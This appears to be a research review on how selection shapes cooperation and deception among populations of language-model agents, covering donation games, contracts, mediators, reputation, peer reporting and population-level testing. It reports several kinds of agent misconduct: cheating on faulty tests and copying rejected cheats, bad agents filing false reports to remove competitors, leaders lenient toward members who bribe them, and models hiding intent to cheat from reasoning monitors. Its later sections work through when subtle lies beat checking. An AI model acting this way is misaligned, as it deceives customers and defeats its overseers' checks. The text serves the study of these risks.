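Predictable checks are even worse. Suppose checkers examine 30% of claims, which would be enough if they chose at random, but they always check prices and delivery dates and never check quality. An agent that exaggerates only about quality keeps the full 20% advantage. Such agents would spread even if none of them had worked out the pattern. Checkers therefore have to examine more than a fifth of every kind of claim, including the kinds that are hard to verify.

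### The donor game

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes reported an early case in which a population of language-model agents became more cooperative under selection. Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round they met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Givers and receivers then swapped roles and found new partners. No pair met twice, so a receiver could never repay its giver.

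An agent that gave nothing could still receive from others, but if everyone gave everything, the average agent would have 30,720 units after 12 rounds. Before giving, an agent saw what its partner had given when it last gave, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and one further step along the chain. An agent could therefore benefit from being generous if other agents rewarded it.

The six richest agents survived each generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the next game. After ten generations, average wealth had risen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fallen with GPT-4o.

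Cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population has to start above some level of generosity for cooperation to take off, though five runs are too few to tell what that level is.

In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that selection contributed to the difference between the models, although the experiment had no neutral condition to rule out mutation bias. New GPT-4o agents were often less generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, whereas new Claude agents tended to be more generous.

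Vallinder and Hughes also let agents punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. More of the Claude runs then became cooperative, although Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to increase cooperation, or the difference may be due to chance. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option.

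The theory behind the game gives a threshold much like the one for checking claims. If giving costs $c$ and brings the receiver $b$, helping only those with a good reputation can resist free riders when

$$q\,b > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that a giver knows its partner's reputation. Since gifts double in value here, givers would need to know it more than half the time. Even then, agents that help everyone can undermine the system. They do just as well while everybody is generous, but if they become common, free riders can exploit them.

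### Rules that reverse the direction of selection

Stronger evidence that selection can favour cooperation comes from work without any rewriting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that reward players for letting others down. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

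A contract can reverse this. If both players agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the partner with 2, so cooperating always scores higher. A mediator instead makes the decision for players who hand it over. It cooperates for both players if both hand over their decision, and defects for a player who does so alone. An agent can then offer to cooperate without risking exploitation.

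Tewolde and colleagues calculated what selection would do by applying the replicator equation to the models' payoffs for 1,000 rounds. On the scale below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Added rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
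| Contracts | 80% | 100% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, including records of earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |

Selection removed GPT-4o when there was no added rule because it cooperated too often, but with contracts it declined because it sometimes defected. Mutation bias can't explain this reversal, because nothing altered the models. The calculation covers only six existing models, so it can't show whether selection would eventually favour a new one that found a loophole in the contracts.

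### Reputation, partners and punishment

Reputation had surprisingly little effect in these games. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues found that adding the records of earlier partners made matters worse, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

Reputation worked much better when agents could explain their judgments. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used another donation game, in which partners never met again but each receiver could post a public comment about the giver. Without comments, four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) never gave anything. With comments, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave every time, o4-mini 98% of the time, and the other two about 70% of the time. Simple good-or-bad ratings were less effective. Most models also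 coped with two attackers who praised each other and criticised everyone else, because agents could compare the comments with their own experience.

Cooperation collapsed when the game had a known end or when agents cared little about future rewards. This is a serious problem with commercial agents, because a seller can retire an agent with a bad reputation and launch the same prompt under a new name. Reputation can restrain such agents only if it carries over to each new agent launched with the same prompt.

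A good record also has to affect whom agents deal with. *SODE* (2026) found that models generally cooperate more with partners of high reputation, and that this difference is larger in reasoning models. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents could also cut their links to defectors, and cooperation in a public goods game rose from 19% to 85%. Agents can't use this remedy in anonymous groups, such as the groups of 64 in which selfish agents took over.

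*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several such remedies in one market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one good and needed two others. Any agent could accept a trading partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Programs that always cheated were added after rounds 50, 100 and 150, reaching a total of 16. The table gives the average benefit to an honest agent, added up over the rounds.

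| Added rule | First 50 rounds, before the cheats joined | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees delivery | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and add partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints with compensation | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

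Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. But the pattern fits other evidence that agents use punishment badly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and agents who contributed more were punished more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Ordinary models contributed between 69% and 94% of what they could, but reasoning models contributed only 27% to 63%. Punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others.

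### Letting agents check one another

A platform with millions of agents can't rely on people to check every claim, so it will probably use other agents to do it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with competing marketing agents, chatbots and fishing fleets. Half of the agents in each population were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the simplest system removed any agent that was reported.

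The bad agents used reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot markets, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. When the fishing fleets included these specially trained agents, their reports were mostly accurate, because a fleet benefits when others stop overfishing.

Ye and Steinhardt got better results by having a small model verify reports and by giving less weight to unreliable reporters. After $v$ accurate and $f$ false reports, a reporter's reliability is

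$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where $k$ sets how harshly the system treats false reports. With $k=3$, a new agent starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.33 after one false report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three. Five accurate reports would bring it back only to 0.27. This system came first or second among five in 11 of 12 settings. It still depends on the verifier, and the experiments didn't include agents that tried to fool the verifier directly.

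An agent with the power to punish may also take bribes. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which groups of five could contribute to a common fund. In most conditions, one leader could fine the others and accept payments from them. When GPT-5.6 Luna played the leader, it fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if they had offered it a payment. Telling it to put the group's earnings first reduced these fines to 2.3 and 0.7, but it still fined members less if they had offered a payment.

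Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders weren't lenient in this way, but they often fined members so heavily that the group lost much of what it gained from cooperating. Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines didn't solve either problem. Baltaji and Varshney added a member who contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point each round. In the GPT groups, adding this member lowered earnings by 15% to 19% when the records were private and by 20% to 26% when they were public. Public records may have shown the other members that bribery worked.

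Even accurate checking can fail to stop cheating from spreading if agents see the work that checkers reject. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, and the record nearly always marked that cheat as rejected. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. A platform that rejects a sales pitch should therefore hide it from other agents as well as withhold its reward.

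### When penalties favour better hiding

Penalties could select for deception that is harder to detect. Suppose checkers examine 30% of claims, and an agent caught lying leaves 80% fewer copies than a truthful one. An unnoticed lie lets an agent leave 20% more copies than a truthful one if the lie is blunt and 15% more if it is subtle, so blunt liars would spread faster if nobody checked. But checkers recognise 90% of the blunt lies they examine and only 20% of the subtle ones. On average, blunt liars therefore leave 7% fewer copies than truthful agents, while subtle liars leave 9% more. Subtle liars would still have an advantage if agents caught lying were deleted.

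Training has already produced something similar. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When developers penalised the model for what the monitor found, the model kept cheating under strong training pressure, but its written reasoning no longer showed that it intended to. The experiment involved selection among behaviours within one model, so it shows that the danger is real but not how quickly a market would produce it.

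Ng and Shen's market shows what harder-to-detect deception might look like. They wrote six versions of a prompt for saboteurs, each drawing on the failures of earlier versions. Crude accusations did little because traders could check the public record. The most damaging version cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Together with a flood of fake offers, this lowered honest agents' benefits by 13.3%. People selected the prompts here, but a market where traders punished only checkable lies could favour the same kind of message.

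Checking can still work despite this objection. If the subtle lie gained only 5%, checking 30% of claims would be just enough to make it unprofitable. Subtle deception may also do less harm than blunt lies, though a half-truth about a medicine could be just as dangerous. An owner can measure the remaining deception with a separate audit whose results don't affect which agents get copied. If they did, agents that also happened to pass this audit would spread, and it would become a worse measure of deception.

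### Liability and payment for results

Liability for deceptive output would make a company pay for the harm its agent does to customers, giving owners a reason to discard an agent that deceives strangers profitably. But victims have to notice the deception, prove it and complain. If a lie earns $20 and only one customer in 50 makes a successful claim, each claim must cost the company more than $1,000, including the lost $20, before lying stops being profitable. A company without that much money could go bankrupt, and its competitors might already have copied its agent's prompt.

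The complaints system in Ng and Shen's market is the closest experimental evidence. A victim paid 1 unit to complain, then received 3 if it won or was fined 2 if it lost. Complaining was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning was above 60%. Agents rarely used the system, and the market did worse than with no added rule. This is evidence against making victims pay and take risks, but we can infer little from it about a regulator that can bring cases on its own.

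Paying only for verified results removes the reward for a false promise without a lawsuit. In the Bidding Arena, where even bidders instructed to be honest made many false claims, a bidder would gain much less by lying to win if the client held the money until delivery. The success of mediators in *CoopEval* and Ng and Shen's market supports this approach, since the mediators also prevented agents from profiting by breaking an agreement.

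Contracts worked best in *CoopEval*'s simple games but did poorly in Ng and Shen's market, where agents broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. They also completed less than a quarter as many trades as agents without added rules, and many refused to sign because they feared the penalty. A remedy can therefore do more harm than the cheating it prevents if honest agents find it too troublesome.

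How well payment for results works also depends on what counts as a result. Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that got no such message and had no teammates' work to see, 4 of 68 agents cheated. A buyer who pays for passing a faulty test therefore selects for agents that exploit the fault. When results take years to appear, as with investment advice, the seller would also wait years to be paid.

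### Limits on copying

Müller and colleagues want central human control over which AI systems replicate. In addition to their evolvability risk assessment, Rana and Singh propose that every variant of a high-impact agent carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. They also want independent logs of risky actions and pre-release tests of whether the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Revocable signatures would let developers withdraw a deceptive prompt from every agent that uses it, which allows a low rate of checking to work.

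No experiment has tested such a system on a population of language-model agents. Its obvious weak point is that anyone can copy a model with public weights and ignore the signature. Server companies could refuse to run unsigned agents, but people could still run them on their own machines.

Control over copying also doesn't determine which agents people will choose to copy. A central authority that approved the agents with the highest sales would select for persuasion just as a shop owner does, and its mistakes would affect every shop. Limits on copying therefore protect better against agents that spread without permission than against obedient agents that mislead customers.

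### Testing populations

Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Vaid's results show that isolated testing can mislead. Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in either case, so testing agents in groups can also reveal differences between models that testing them alone would miss.

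Willis and colleagues propose a test that developers could run before releasing a model. They mix the model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of up to 256 and measure how quickly the group's earnings fall as selfish strategies become more common. The strategies are short programs, so developers can also read them and reject dangerous ones.

Such tests need many repetitions. If cooperation fails in two runs out of five, as it did with Claude in the donor game, a single run has a 60% chance of missing the problem, and five runs have an 8% chance of all missing it. The repetitions needn't be expensive, since one Claude run of the donor game cost $10.21.

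Choosing the right population to test an agent against is harder. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, the small model Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest after selection had changed their proportions. So a developer that tests a new agent only against today's competitors may learn little about how it will behave, or how well it will do, once some of them have disappeared.
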